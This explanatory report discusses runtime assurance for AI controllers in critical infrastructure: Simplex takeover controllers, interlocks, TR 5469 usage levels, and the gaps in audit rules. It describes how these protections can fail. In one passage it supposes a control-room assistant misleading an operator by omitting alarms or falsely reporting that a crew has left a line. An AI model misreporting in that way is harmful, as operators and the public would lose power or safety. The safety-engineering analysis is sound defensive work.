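Hobbs and colleagues describe the central idea of runtime assurance as separating the enforcement of safety limits from everything else a controller does. The safety check then gets no harder as the AI becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when the vendor changes the AI, which removes much of the problem with monthly updates. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

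### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, its original purpose was to let engineers try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical equipment. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts:

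- a complex controller that performs well but comes with no safety guarantee
- a simple controller designed to keep the equipment safe, perhaps less efficiently
- a decision module that switches between them.

The simple controller can be less capable than the complex one. An AI that fills a water tank might weigh electricity prices against tomorrow's demand, while the simple controller only closes a valve. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this separating capability from authority, because the AI can propose any action but affects the equipment only while the protection allows it.

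The switching rule is the hardest part to get right. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. If a car can brake at a rate a and is a distance d from the wall, it can stop only if its speed v satisfies

v ≤ √(2ad).

A car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared and has 25 metres left to stop must be travelling at no more than 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. The decision module has to switch to the simple controller before the car exceeds that speed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses the term "recoverable" for states from which the simple controller can keep the equipment safe. Designers commonly leave a margin within the recoverable states, based on how fast conditions can change and the time between the module's checks.

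Designers also have to decide when the AI gets control back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that in the traditional design, the simple controller stays in control permanently. Newer designs often return control to the AI once the equipment is well inside the safe region.

### A water tank with an AI at the valve

Suppose an AI controls the valve that fills a town's water tank, and the water must not rise above 5.0 metres. At full inflow the level rises 0.2 metres a minute. The valve takes three minutes to close, and a separate protective controller checks the level once a minute. (These figures are invented.)

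At one check, the water might be just below the level at which the protective controller takes over. By the next check, a minute later, it could have risen 0.2 metres. The valve then takes three minutes to close, during which the water can rise another 0.6 metres. The protective controller must therefore take over at 4.2 metres, which is 0.8 metres below the limit.

If the sensor may read 0.3 metres low, the water could already be at 4.2 metres when the reading is 3.9, so the controller has to take over at a reading of 3.9 metres:

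takeover reading = limit − rate of rise × (check interval + closing time) − sensor error

5.0 − 0.2 × (1 + 3) − 0.3 = 3.9 m.

This calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes full inflow until the valve has closed. If the flow fell steadily as the valve closed, those three minutes would add only 0.3 metres, and the takeover reading could be 4.2 metres even with the inaccurate sensor. But some valves let most of the flow through until they are nearly shut, so the engineer would have to measure this one first.

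The safety margin costs storage space, and the formula shows how much of it better equipment would recover.

| Change to the tank | Takeover reading |
|---|---|
| None | 3.9 m |
| Check the level every 10 seconds | 4.06 m |
| Use a sensor that reads at most 0.1 m low | 4.1 m |
| Fit a valve that closes in one minute | 4.3 m |
| Add a second inlet that doubles the inflow | 3.1 m |

The last row shows how the protection can become unsafe even if nobody changes it. If the utility adds the second inlet but leaves the setting at 3.9 metres, the water could reach 5.8 metres.

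The AI should not regain control of the valve as soon as the reading falls below 3.9 metres, because it might reopen the valve immediately and force another takeover. The engineer could set a return level of 3.0 metres, so that each takeover ends with plenty of room in the tank.

### What the auditor can verify

An auditor can check the tank's protection without examining the AI model's internals, because the claim that the tank won't overflow now depends on five ordinary facts.

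| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| The level rises by at most 0.2 m a minute | Open the valve fully when demand is lowest and time the rise |
| The valve closes within three minutes | Time it at full flow |
| The controller checks the level every minute | Read its short program and its log |
| The sensor reads at most 0.3 m low | Compare it with a measuring tape at several levels |
| The AI cannot override a takeover | Send "open" commands during a takeover and see whether the valve moves |

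The auditor can also test everything together by replacing the AI with a program that always requests full inflow. For safety, the engineer first lowers the takeover reading by a metre, to 2.9 metres. If the protection works as claimed, the water will stop rising before 4.0 metres. No AI could request more water than this program does, so the result covers every version of the model, including future ones.

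The protective controller can also fail, so the utility still needs evidence that it is reliable, judged by the safety integrity levels described earlier. That evidence is much easier to produce for a short program with one input than for a neural network.

After an incident, the takeover log would show when the reading passed 3.9 metres and when the valve closed. If the tank overflowed anyway, either at least one of the five claims is false or the controller failed, and an engineer can check other tanks for the same fault. None of this explains why the AI kept sending requests for water, or shows that it was running the tank economically.

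### A neural network that balances a rod

Nesti and colleagues tested the Simplex design on real hardware by having a small neural network balance a rod upright on the end of a motor-driven arm. The network ran under Linux, and the protective software ran separately on the same chip. Software between them kept a fault on the network's side from spreading. Only the protective side could read the sensors or drive the motor.

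The decision module described the machine by four numbers, the angle and speed of the arm and of the rod. It combined them into one instability index,

index = xᵀPx,

where x is the list of four numbers and P is a fixed table of weights. The index is 0 when the rod is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the researchers calculated that the simple controller could recover. The module switched to the simple controller when the index passed 1, and back to the network when it fell below 0.1.

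In a recorded run, someone pushed the rod hard and the network began to lose control of it. The module switched to the simple controller, which steadied the rod, and the network then took over again. The run shows the mechanism working but doesn't measure how often it fails.

The protection needed little computing time. Over 10,000 cycles, calculating the index took at most 0.4 millionths of a second. The slowest cycle that included the neural network took 3.98 thousandths of a second, just inside the limit of 4. The module also checked whether the network's answers arrived on time, so either a late or a bad answer could trigger a takeover.

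Nesti and colleagues don't know the exact edge of the recoverable region. They approximated it from a mathematical model of the machine, then varied the model's values by 5% and found no unrecoverable states among those they sampled along the approximate edge. They note that this sampling provides no absolute guarantee. Strict safety also requires predicting the machine's next state before allowing each command, but they left out this step because of limits on time and computing power. The omission caused no problem in their experiments.

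### Separate safety systems, filters and one-way data

Factories and refineries have long used separate protection of this kind, called a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensor, logic, and valve or switch, and it only acts to bring the process to a safe state when a reading passes a limit. For the tank, this could be a separate level sensor wired to a second inlet valve. Unlike the simple controller in a Simplex design, it usually leaves the process stopped until someone restarts it.

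The international standards bodies ISO and IEC discuss protection for AI systems in technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical national edition under the same title in 2024. TR 5469 repeats an established order of preference. Engineers should first make the equipment safe by design, then add protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. For the tank, a smaller inlet pipe would be preferable to a more sophisticated controller.

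An action filter sits between the AI and the equipment and changes or blocks commands outside a permitted range. In Google's data centres, the local control system acts as one by checking the AI's cooling settings against its own limits. TR 5469 calls this arrangement a "safety cage" and warns that simple limits can be so tight that the AI does little more than follow them.

Simple limits can also be too weak. A filter that never lets the tank's valve open more than 80% would only delay the overflow. The filter has to take the water level into account, because the danger depends on how much water is already in the tank. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that choose the safe command closest to the AI's command, which can be gentler than a full takeover. If such a filter has already halved the inflow, for example, the valve doesn't have to start closing until the reading reaches 4.3 metres.

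If an AI system only needs to receive data, engineers can remove its ability to send commands. CISA recommends that operators push selected data out of the OT network through one-way transfers and an audited holding area that passes it to business networks. An AI on the business side can then forecast demand or plan maintenance, but it has no connection back to a valve. If the holding area keeps dated copies, auditors can see exactly what data the AI received. This setup doesn't work for an AI that controls a valve, because that AI must send commands back into the OT network.

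### How the standards grade uses of AI

TR 5469, published on 8 January 2024, is a technical report, so it provides information rather than requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards don't yet cover AI and that some forbid it. It gives an example scheme with six usage levels to help engineers decide what each use of AI needs. The right-hand column of the table applies these levels to the water tank.

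| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A neural network decides when to close the emergency valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A model looks for wear in the emergency valve |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system, for a function that can decide automatically | A coding tool writes the emergency valve's program |
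| B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, for a function that cannot decide | A coding tool writes the valve's diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An AI controls the normal inflow, which changes how often the emergency valve has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated, so it has no effect on it | An AI plans maintenance from exported data |

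TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. Deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III than Class I.

At level D, existing methods are enough for any class of AI, because isolation provides the protection. At levels A1 to C, TR 5469 offers no accepted route for Class III, and the AI is not allowed to keep learning once it is in service. The tank's AI is at level C even with a perfect protective controller, because its behaviour determines how often that controller has to act.

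A more demanding document, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The scope of the first part includes using non-AI safety functions to protect a system that contains AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards institute DIN that lists the guidance as a second project. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* shows that the third part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) still described TS 22440 as under development.

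The draft also covers AI that is not installed in the plant. It has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical products. The appendix could help with PLC code written by AI.

Kindermann (2025) wrote in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that work on the specifications was moving towards managing requirements and versions and proving that a safety concept is valid. Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, thought that an engineer who used AI for safety today would have to justify taking the risk, but might someday have to justify leaving AI out when it could have prevented an accident.

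### Protecting the breaker instead of the assistant

The control-room assistant can't have a protective controller like the tank's, because the second line's relay trips half a second after the operator closes the breaker. The protection has to work before the breaker closes.

Engineers could do this with an interlock, which blocks a command unless certain conditions hold. When anyone tries to close the breaker, the interlock calculates the new current on every affected line and blocks the command if any line would exceed its relay setting. It works the same way whether the idea came from the assistant or the operator, just as the F-16's system works whoever is flying. An auditor could test the interlock with deliberately bad commands, without access to the language model.

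The interlock only works if engineers know where the safe region ends. For the tank, that limit is one number, but for a grid it depends on every line's load and on which breakers are open. Hobbs and colleagues write that methods for calculating safe regions in advance generally don't scale to complex systems and may produce a region much smaller than the real one. An interlock can avoid some of this work by simulating only the current command. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks made during operation can replace advance proof that the backup controller is safe.

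Even then, the guarantee depends on an accurate model of the equipment. If the interlock's database gives the relay setting as 700 amperes when it is really 600, the interlock will allow the command and the town will lose power.

Shared sensors cause a related problem. In Nesti and colleagues' experiment, the neural network and its protection used the same two position sensors, so a faulty sensor could have given both a wrong reading. The tank's AI and protective controller would have the same weakness if they shared a level sensor. The control room's interlock should read the setting directly from the relay, not from the database the assistant uses. It should also measure the current separately where it can.

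### When taking over causes harm

Each takeover is a chance for the protection to fail. Suppose the tank's protective controller fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. The tank will overflow about once in 1,000 years if the AI forces the controller to act once a year, but about once in 2.7 years if the AI forces it to act every day. An auditor should therefore check how often the controller takes over, as well as whether each takeover succeeded.

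Frequent takeovers can also do harm even when they work. They wear out valves, and Nesti and colleagues warn that switching back and forth between two controllers can itself make equipment unstable. Operators would learn to bypass an interlock that often blocked safe commands, and might then bypass it when a command was unsafe. They may need a bypass for real emergencies, but the system should record who used it and why.

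The protective action may also be unsafe. A car's backup can stop the car, but an aircraft's backup might have to fly in circles. Closing the tank's inlet prevents an overflow but also cuts off the supply. If the water is 4.5 metres deep, customers draw it down by 0.1 metres a minute and firefighters need at least 1.0 metre, staff have 35 minutes to restore the flow.

In the invented storm, the town lost power because the relay tripped to protect the line. An interlock would have prevented that trip by keeping the breaker open, but customers already without power would have had to wait until the operator found another route.

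Switching off the assistant can also be unsafe, because the operator would lose its help when alarms are arriving fastest. CISA advises operators to set thresholds at which a system returns to non-AI methods, and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI. The grid operator could set the threshold at 30 seconds without an answer, or three recommendations in a row that fail in the simulation. The screen would then change automatically to an alarm list sorted by fixed rules. This fallback helps only if the shift has practised using the list, and it needs its own computer so that it doesn't fail with the assistant.

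### What a filter on commands cannot catch

An interlock examines commands, but much of the assistant's influence comes from what it tells the operator. If the assistant leaves an overheating transformer out of its summary, she may do nothing, and the interlock has no command to block. If it wrongly tells her that a repair crew has left a line, she may turn the power back on. An interlock that checks only currents would allow this, because the currents would be normal.

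Engineers can add a condition for each mistake they foresee, such as requiring the crew's own sign-off before anyone makes a line live. They can also show the original alarms beside the summary, but they can't write a rule for every misleading sentence. CISA states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology (OT). The assistant formally only advises the operator, but if she has no time to check its claim about the crew, it has in effect made the safety decision.

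TR 5469 would probably place the assistant at level C, because its advice affects how often the relay has to act. A one-way data link would not move it to level D, because the operator would still use its advice when she operates the breaker. If its language model counts as Class III, TR 5469 offers no accepted way to reduce the risk enough.

A filter can also miss a slow loss of safety margin, as in the earlier example of five lines. Suppose that over a summer the assistant recommends small load transfers that raise the second line's usual evening current from 450 amperes to 590. The interlock allows every transfer because each leaves the current below the relay's setting of 600. On a hot evening, air conditioners raise the current to 610 amperes and the relay trips, although nobody has operated a breaker.

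The interlock would have to check the remaining margin as well as the immediate result. It could block any transfer that breaks the N-1 rule or leaves a margin of less than 100 amperes. In this example, the 100-ampere limit would have stopped the transfers at 500 amperes.

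## Who has to audit these systems now, and under which rules?

If the invented storm had happened in December 2026, none of the rules described here would have required an outsider to audit the assistant's recommendation. Some cover the equipment around the assistant or the company that developed its language model. The EU duties that best fit the assistant don't start until December 2027.

| Regime | Who is bound | What they must record | Who checks | In force in December 2026? |
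|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's guidance on AI in OT | Nobody | Nothing, though it recommends detailed logs | Nobody | Published, but voluntary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and users of the AI | Technical documents and automatic logs | The supplier first, then national authorities | No, they start on 2 December 2027 |
| NERC's reliability standards | Owners, operators and users of the North American bulk grid | Evidence that they met each standard | NERC and six regional bodies | Yes, for grid reliability in general |
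| Arizona's inquiry | Nobody, beyond answering questions | Nothing | The state utility regulator | An open inquiry, not a rule |
| NIST's AI framework | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | Voluntary, with an infrastructure version in preparation |
| Illinois audits | Developers of the most powerful AI models | Evidence for the audit | The developer's auditor | No, audits start in 2028 |

### CISA's guidance for operational technology

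In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published guidance with four principles. Operators should understand AI and its risks, consider whether a particular use in OT is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The second includes asking whether an established technology would do the job, a more general form of Rudin's question about readable models.

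CISA distinguishes between explaining a single decision and explaining how a system works as a whole. It advises operators to request outputs with clear documentation of how the AI reached them, and to explore readable models where possible. An operator who receives such documentation could still be misled, because a language model's written reasons may leave out what influenced it.

For audit trails, CISA recommends keeping complete logs and giving the AI its own identity in them, so that an investigator can't mistake its actions for an engineer's. It also warns that a thorough audit trail of AI decisions may be hard to produce, even where regulators require one.

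CISA warns against using language models to make safety decisions but gives no test for when advice becomes a decision. It also states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. A grid operator could therefore claim to follow the guidance because a person closes the breaker, even if that person has no time to check the model's advice.

In a fictional example from the guidance, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and sets targets such as cutting downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. An auditor could check both targets. But the safety requirement is only that false alarms be "rare", with no number, so an auditor would find safety harder to measure than savings.

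The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duties. It lets an operator rely on proof that the vendor carried out its own security audit, which wouldn't be an independent check. After an accident, though, a lawyer could cite the guidance as evidence of what a careful operator would have done. In a legal overview for power generators, Mondaq (2026) lists negligence claims over poor oversight, testing or validation among the ways a court might deal with an AI failure.

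### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That list does not include air traffic or railways, and other EU laws deal with their equipment.

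A safety component either performs a safety function or could endanger people or property if it failed. The Act's introduction lists water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as examples, and excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A tool that forecasts next week's electricity demand would probably not qualify, although a bad forecast can contribute to a shortage.

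The control-room assistant is harder to classify because its supplier might describe it as a tool for summarising alarms, even though its bad advice can black out a town. The classification depends on the purpose the supplier states, including in its instructions and advertising. The Act also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human's assessment. A supplier that relies on this exemption has to document its reasons, so an auditor could compare them with what the sales staff promised.

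If the assistant is high-risk, its supplier must design it to record events automatically. The Act lists minimum log contents for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, but not for infrastructure systems. A log could therefore satisfy the Act and still lack something needed for a replay, such as the exact documents the assistant retrieved. Both the supplier and the company using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. That is longer than the 120 days NERC allows for investigating a relay, but it doesn't help with records that only the language model's developer holds.

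The supplier must also make human oversight possible. The people overseeing the system have to be able to understand its limits, reject its output and stop it, and the Act mentions automation bias. The company using the system has to assign people with the necessary training and authority. An auditor could check that training and authority through certificates and job descriptions, but would need something like the planted-error drills described earlier to find out whether operators catch bad advice.

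For most infrastructure AI, the Act requires the supplier, not an outside assessor, to check the system against the requirements, prepare the technical file and declare that the system complies. National authorities can later demand the documents and, under some conditions, the source code. The exception is AI that is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, for which other EU laws already require outside assessment.

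Incident reporting will have a gap too. Suppliers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it. A power outage that lasts one evening is probably not irreversible, so suppliers might never report it under these rules unless someone was seriously hurt or property was badly damaged.

None of these high-risk duties applied in December 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The 2024 text also exempts most systems already in service when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. If the cutoff for that exemption moves to the new date, a company that installs the assistant in November 2027 could avoid the duties for years, as long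 as the vendor's updates don't count as significant design changes.

### NERC's standards and models that keep changing

NERC has the strongest powers of any body in the table, but only over a limited part of the grid. According to its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, filed with the US Department of Energy in April 2024, more than 1,800 registered organisations keep evidence that they comply with over 100 standards. NERC and its six regional bodies examine that evidence in full or by sampling. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the standards, which are mandatory.

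NERC's standards apply to the bulk power system, which excludes local distribution. NERC's requirement to investigate the relay therefore applies only if the two lines feeding the invented town are part of the bulk system. Even then, the owner has to find out whether the relay misoperated, but not why an AI assistant recommended the switching that overloaded the line.

NERC's security standards come closer to covering the assistant itself. They require controls on access, changes and vulnerabilities for computer systems that the bulk grid depends on. Mondaq warns that companies may struggle to meet these requirements when suppliers update AI models often or the models run with little human oversight.

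CIP-010, the standard for managing changes, starts from a baseline, a record of the software versions on a system, and requires the operator to authorise and document departures from it. This works when the vendor delivers version 3.2 of the assistant as a file. But if version 3.1 sends its questions to a language model over the internet, the model's developer can replace that model without changing the installed software. The baseline would still correctly list version 3.1, although the assistant's advice had changed.

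A company that runs the model on its own computers avoids hidden updates, because it can see when the model changes. NERC's rules limit cloud services inside the protected systems, so hidden updates are a bigger risk for tools just outside them. NERC's definition of those systems centres on equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. An assistant whose advice operators follow during a storm could meet that definition. A tool that plans the next day's maintenance probably would not, even if it leads someone to take the wrong line out of service.

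A company can't avoid a penalty by blaming the software. Mondaq leaves open whether a violation caused by AI brings the same exposure as one caused by a person, but notes that penalties can follow unintentional violations. NERC considers whether management was involved, whether the company reported the problem itself, and whether it had a compliance programme. These factors give a company a reason to keep good records of its AI, though no standard lists what those records should contain.

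AI may also change how NERC audits. In its 2024 comments, NERC suggested that AI could assess routine compliance evidence and leave staff to review the cases it flagged. That might help with the enormous volume of documents, but staff would not see violations the AI missed, so someone would also have to check a random sample of the unflagged cases. NERC also suggested that AI could adapt protection settings automatically. The relay's setting might then be 600 amperes in the morning and 650 in the evening, and an investigator would need a record of every change.

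### State regulators and the Arizona inquiry

State utility commissions oversee much of the local distribution that NERC's standards leave out. According to Mondaq, no state commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations by August 2026. Only Arizona's had opened a formal examination of AI in the energy industry, asking electric, gas and water utilities how they used AI in forecasting, procurement and planning.

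The Arizona Corporation Commission held its workshop on 21 October and published highlights six days later, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The workshop's stated subject was the use of AI to deliver energy and water "more efficiently and reliably", so the commission was examining what AI could do for customers at least as much as how to check it. A workshop doesn't require utilities to keep logs or admit auditors.

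Rappaport doubts that utilities will cooperate even with that. His opinion piece *Marquez Peterson puts hot potato in ACC's lap*, whose title names the commissioner behind the inquiry, argues that utilities earn about 10% on spending the commission approves, and so would rather build new lines than use AI to get more out of existing ones. He offers little evidence about AI, and utilities elsewhere have adopted it. But the incentive he describes could affect audits too, because a regulated utility will accept an audit more readily if it can recover the cost from customers.

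The inquiry could still produce something close to the system-by-system survey that other states lack, if the commission publishes the utilities' answers in comparable form. But the three uses the commission asked about are mostly planning work, and they leave out control-room advice, AI-written control code and tools that staff use without approval.

### Why an audit of the developer is not an audit of the utility

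NIST's AI Risk Management Framework gives organisations a voluntary method for identifying and managing AI risks, and CISA recommends it to operators. NIST is also working on a profile that would adapt the framework to critical infrastructure. The profile wouldn't be binding by itself, but if a regulator or buyer wrote it into a rule or contract, auditors would have a standard to apply.

Other laws focus on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI. Illinois will require audits of these developers from 2028. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* lists California, New York and the EU as requiring AI incident reporting, although New York's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Until the EU's high-risk duties begin, these reporting rules mainly apply to developers of powerful models, and a grid operator that only uses such a model has no equivalent duty.

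An auditor might find that the developer of the assistant's language model tested the model properly, protected its weights and kept its safety commitments. Even if all of that was true on the evening of the storm, the vendor might have written hidden instructions that never mention relay settings, or the operator might have connected the assistant to last year's database. The developer's auditor would have no reason to examine the instructions or the database connection.

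An audit of the utility's use would also need tests that include the local procedures, grid layout and staff. A developer's safety plan usually concentrates on extreme dangers, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and a model can pass every test for those and still be poor at reading a switching procedure.

Audits of developers are still useful to utilities. They could confirm which tests the developer ran, whether it keeps old versions of the model, and whether it tells customers about serious faults. A small waterworks could not establish these things alone. But it would need access to the findings, and someone would still have to examine what the vendor and the waterworks built on top of the model.

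### Proposals for closing the gap

In *Load-Bearing*, an agenda published on 3 December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues address federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies. They apply lessons from earlier technologies to AI in all kinds of critical infrastructure. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and argue that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They want action soon, before changing course becomes too difficult or expensive.

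The comparison is a better argument for acting early than for any particular audit rule. Utilities did add internet connections faster than they secured them, but that history doesn't show which early rules would have worked. The case for acting early is stronger because lock-in and lost manual skills already make AI harder to remove the longer a company uses it.

AAIGF-E is a proposed framework of 111 controls that covers only electricity. A control is a specific measure that someone can check, such as keeping a record of every model version. A list of controls suits auditors better than a broad agenda does, because two auditors can compare their results control by control. But even if a company satisfied each of the 111 controls separately, one wrong database entry could make several of them ineffective at once.

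Governments could use the Carnegie agenda to decide which companies need oversight and who should provide it. A regulator could then use a list such as AAIGF-E for the inspection, though AAIGF-E is designed for electricity and wouldn't help a waterworks much. Neither proposal is binding until a regulator adopts it or a law or contract requires it.

The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the US government to designate the AI industry itself as critical infrastructure. It argues that existing rules don't adequately manage risks across the whole sector and that designation would improve coordination. Designation could help with failures that many companies share, because it would give officials a reason to map who depends on which model. But it would not by itself give an auditor access to a vendor's logs.

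### The operators' objections

Operators can object that new audits would duplicate existing ones. A company that generates power for the bulk grid already keeps evidence for NERC, and Mondaq describes a growing set of state bills with competing standards. A company working in five states might have to document the same model in five different ways without making it any safer.

Cost is a particular problem for small operators. CSET's workshop report, *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, lists differences in resources among its findings. A large utility can hire machine learning specialists, while a rural waterworks may have only a handful of employees. If an audit costs more than the AI saves, the waterworks will either give up a useful tool or use it without telling anyone.

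Sharing the work would reduce both problems. As an invented example, suppose 100 utilities use the same assistant, and a full audit takes 400 hours for the model and the vendor's software plus 100 hours for the local installation. Separate audits would take 50,000 hours. One shared audit of the product and 100 local audits would take 10,400 hours, about a fifth as much. But if the shared auditor overlooks a flaw, all 100 utilities will rely on the same mistake, so a second team should repeat the most important tests.

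Delay can also cause harm. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, whose members include nearly 50 large companies, says that both inaction and change carry risk, according to Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*. The alliance was discussing cyberattacks and voluntary guidance, but the same reasoning applies to audits. If an audit takes 60 days and the vendor releases a version every 30, two newer versions will be out before the auditor approves the first, and one of them may contain an urgent security fix.

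This is a good reason not to require a full audit before every update, but a weak argument against audits in general. A regulator could require full audits only for major changes and let operators install urgent fixes immediately, with a review afterwards. The alliance itself calls for careful testing and staged rollouts, and both produce records that an auditor could use.

### The case for making audits and reports compulsory

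CISA's voluntary guidance tells operators to negotiate with vendors for disclosure and for the right to switch AI features off, but many operators lack the bargaining power to get these terms. A vendor with thousands of customers can refuse a request from one waterworks. It would have to comply with a legal requirement that applied to every sale, so compulsory rules could help small operators, provided those rules bind vendors as well as their customers.

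The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assuring Intelligence* claims that independent validation and incident reporting can give a country's AI companies a commercial advantage, because buyers trust products that someone has checked. This prediction isn't specific to infrastructure. A utility choosing between two assistants would find comparable audits of both useful, but it might still buy the cheaper one.

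Incident reporting is easier to justify than a full audit because it costs little when nothing goes wrong. The main difficulty is deciding what to report. US rules still in preparation in August 2026 will require generators to report substantial cyber incidents, including breaches involving AI. The rules probably won't cover bad advice from an assistant that nobody attacked. If reports were required only after a blackout, regulators would miss cases in which an operator noticed bad advice and rejected it, and those near misses could reveal a flaw before it does damage.

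There may also be no one ready to act on a report. The Future Society points out that "reporting is not response", and that no US federal plan governs what happens when an AI system becomes dangerously capable. Infrastructure has a smaller version of this problem. If three utilities report similar bad advice from an AI system, someone needs the authority to warn the others and make the vendor withdraw that version.

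### The parts of the chain that no auditor covers

The table follows the storm from the developer to the relay and asks what outside check the rules described here required in December 2026.

| Part of the chain | What could have gone wrong | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | A new version gives worse switching advice | Incident reporting in some places, but no test of switching advice |
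| Vendor of the assistant | Its hidden instructions leave out relay settings | None |
| The grid operator's installation | The assistant reads an outdated database | NERC's security standards, if they cover the system |
| The operator on shift | She accepts bad advice without checking | None specific to her use of the assistant |
| The relay | Its setting is wrong | NERC's misoperation standard, if the line is part of the bulk grid |
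| Other companies with the same model | The same flaw affects them too | None |

The vendor is the most serious omission from these rules, because it decides what information the language model receives and how the answer appears on the screen. NERC can penalise a grid operator for managing a system badly, but its standards don't bind a software vendor merely for selling one. The operator can pass duties on by contract if the vendor agrees. From December 2027, EU rules will bind such vendors directly if their products count as high-risk, although the vendors will still do the first check themselves.

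Nobody is responsible for comparing these systems across companies either, though electricity trading shows that a regulator can do it. FERC has a surveillance division that monitors how algorithms behave across organised power markets, and Mondaq warns generators that using similar AI models could look like collusion even if nobody intended it. FERC has a chance of noticing if fifteen companies' trading tools all raise their prices together, but no equivalent body is watching for fifteen control-room assistants that all start recommending the same unsafe transfer.

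The table does not cover AI-written control code or shadow AI. Existing rules may still require a utility to test a new program or record a changed setting, but the auditor would learn about the AI only if someone had documented its use.
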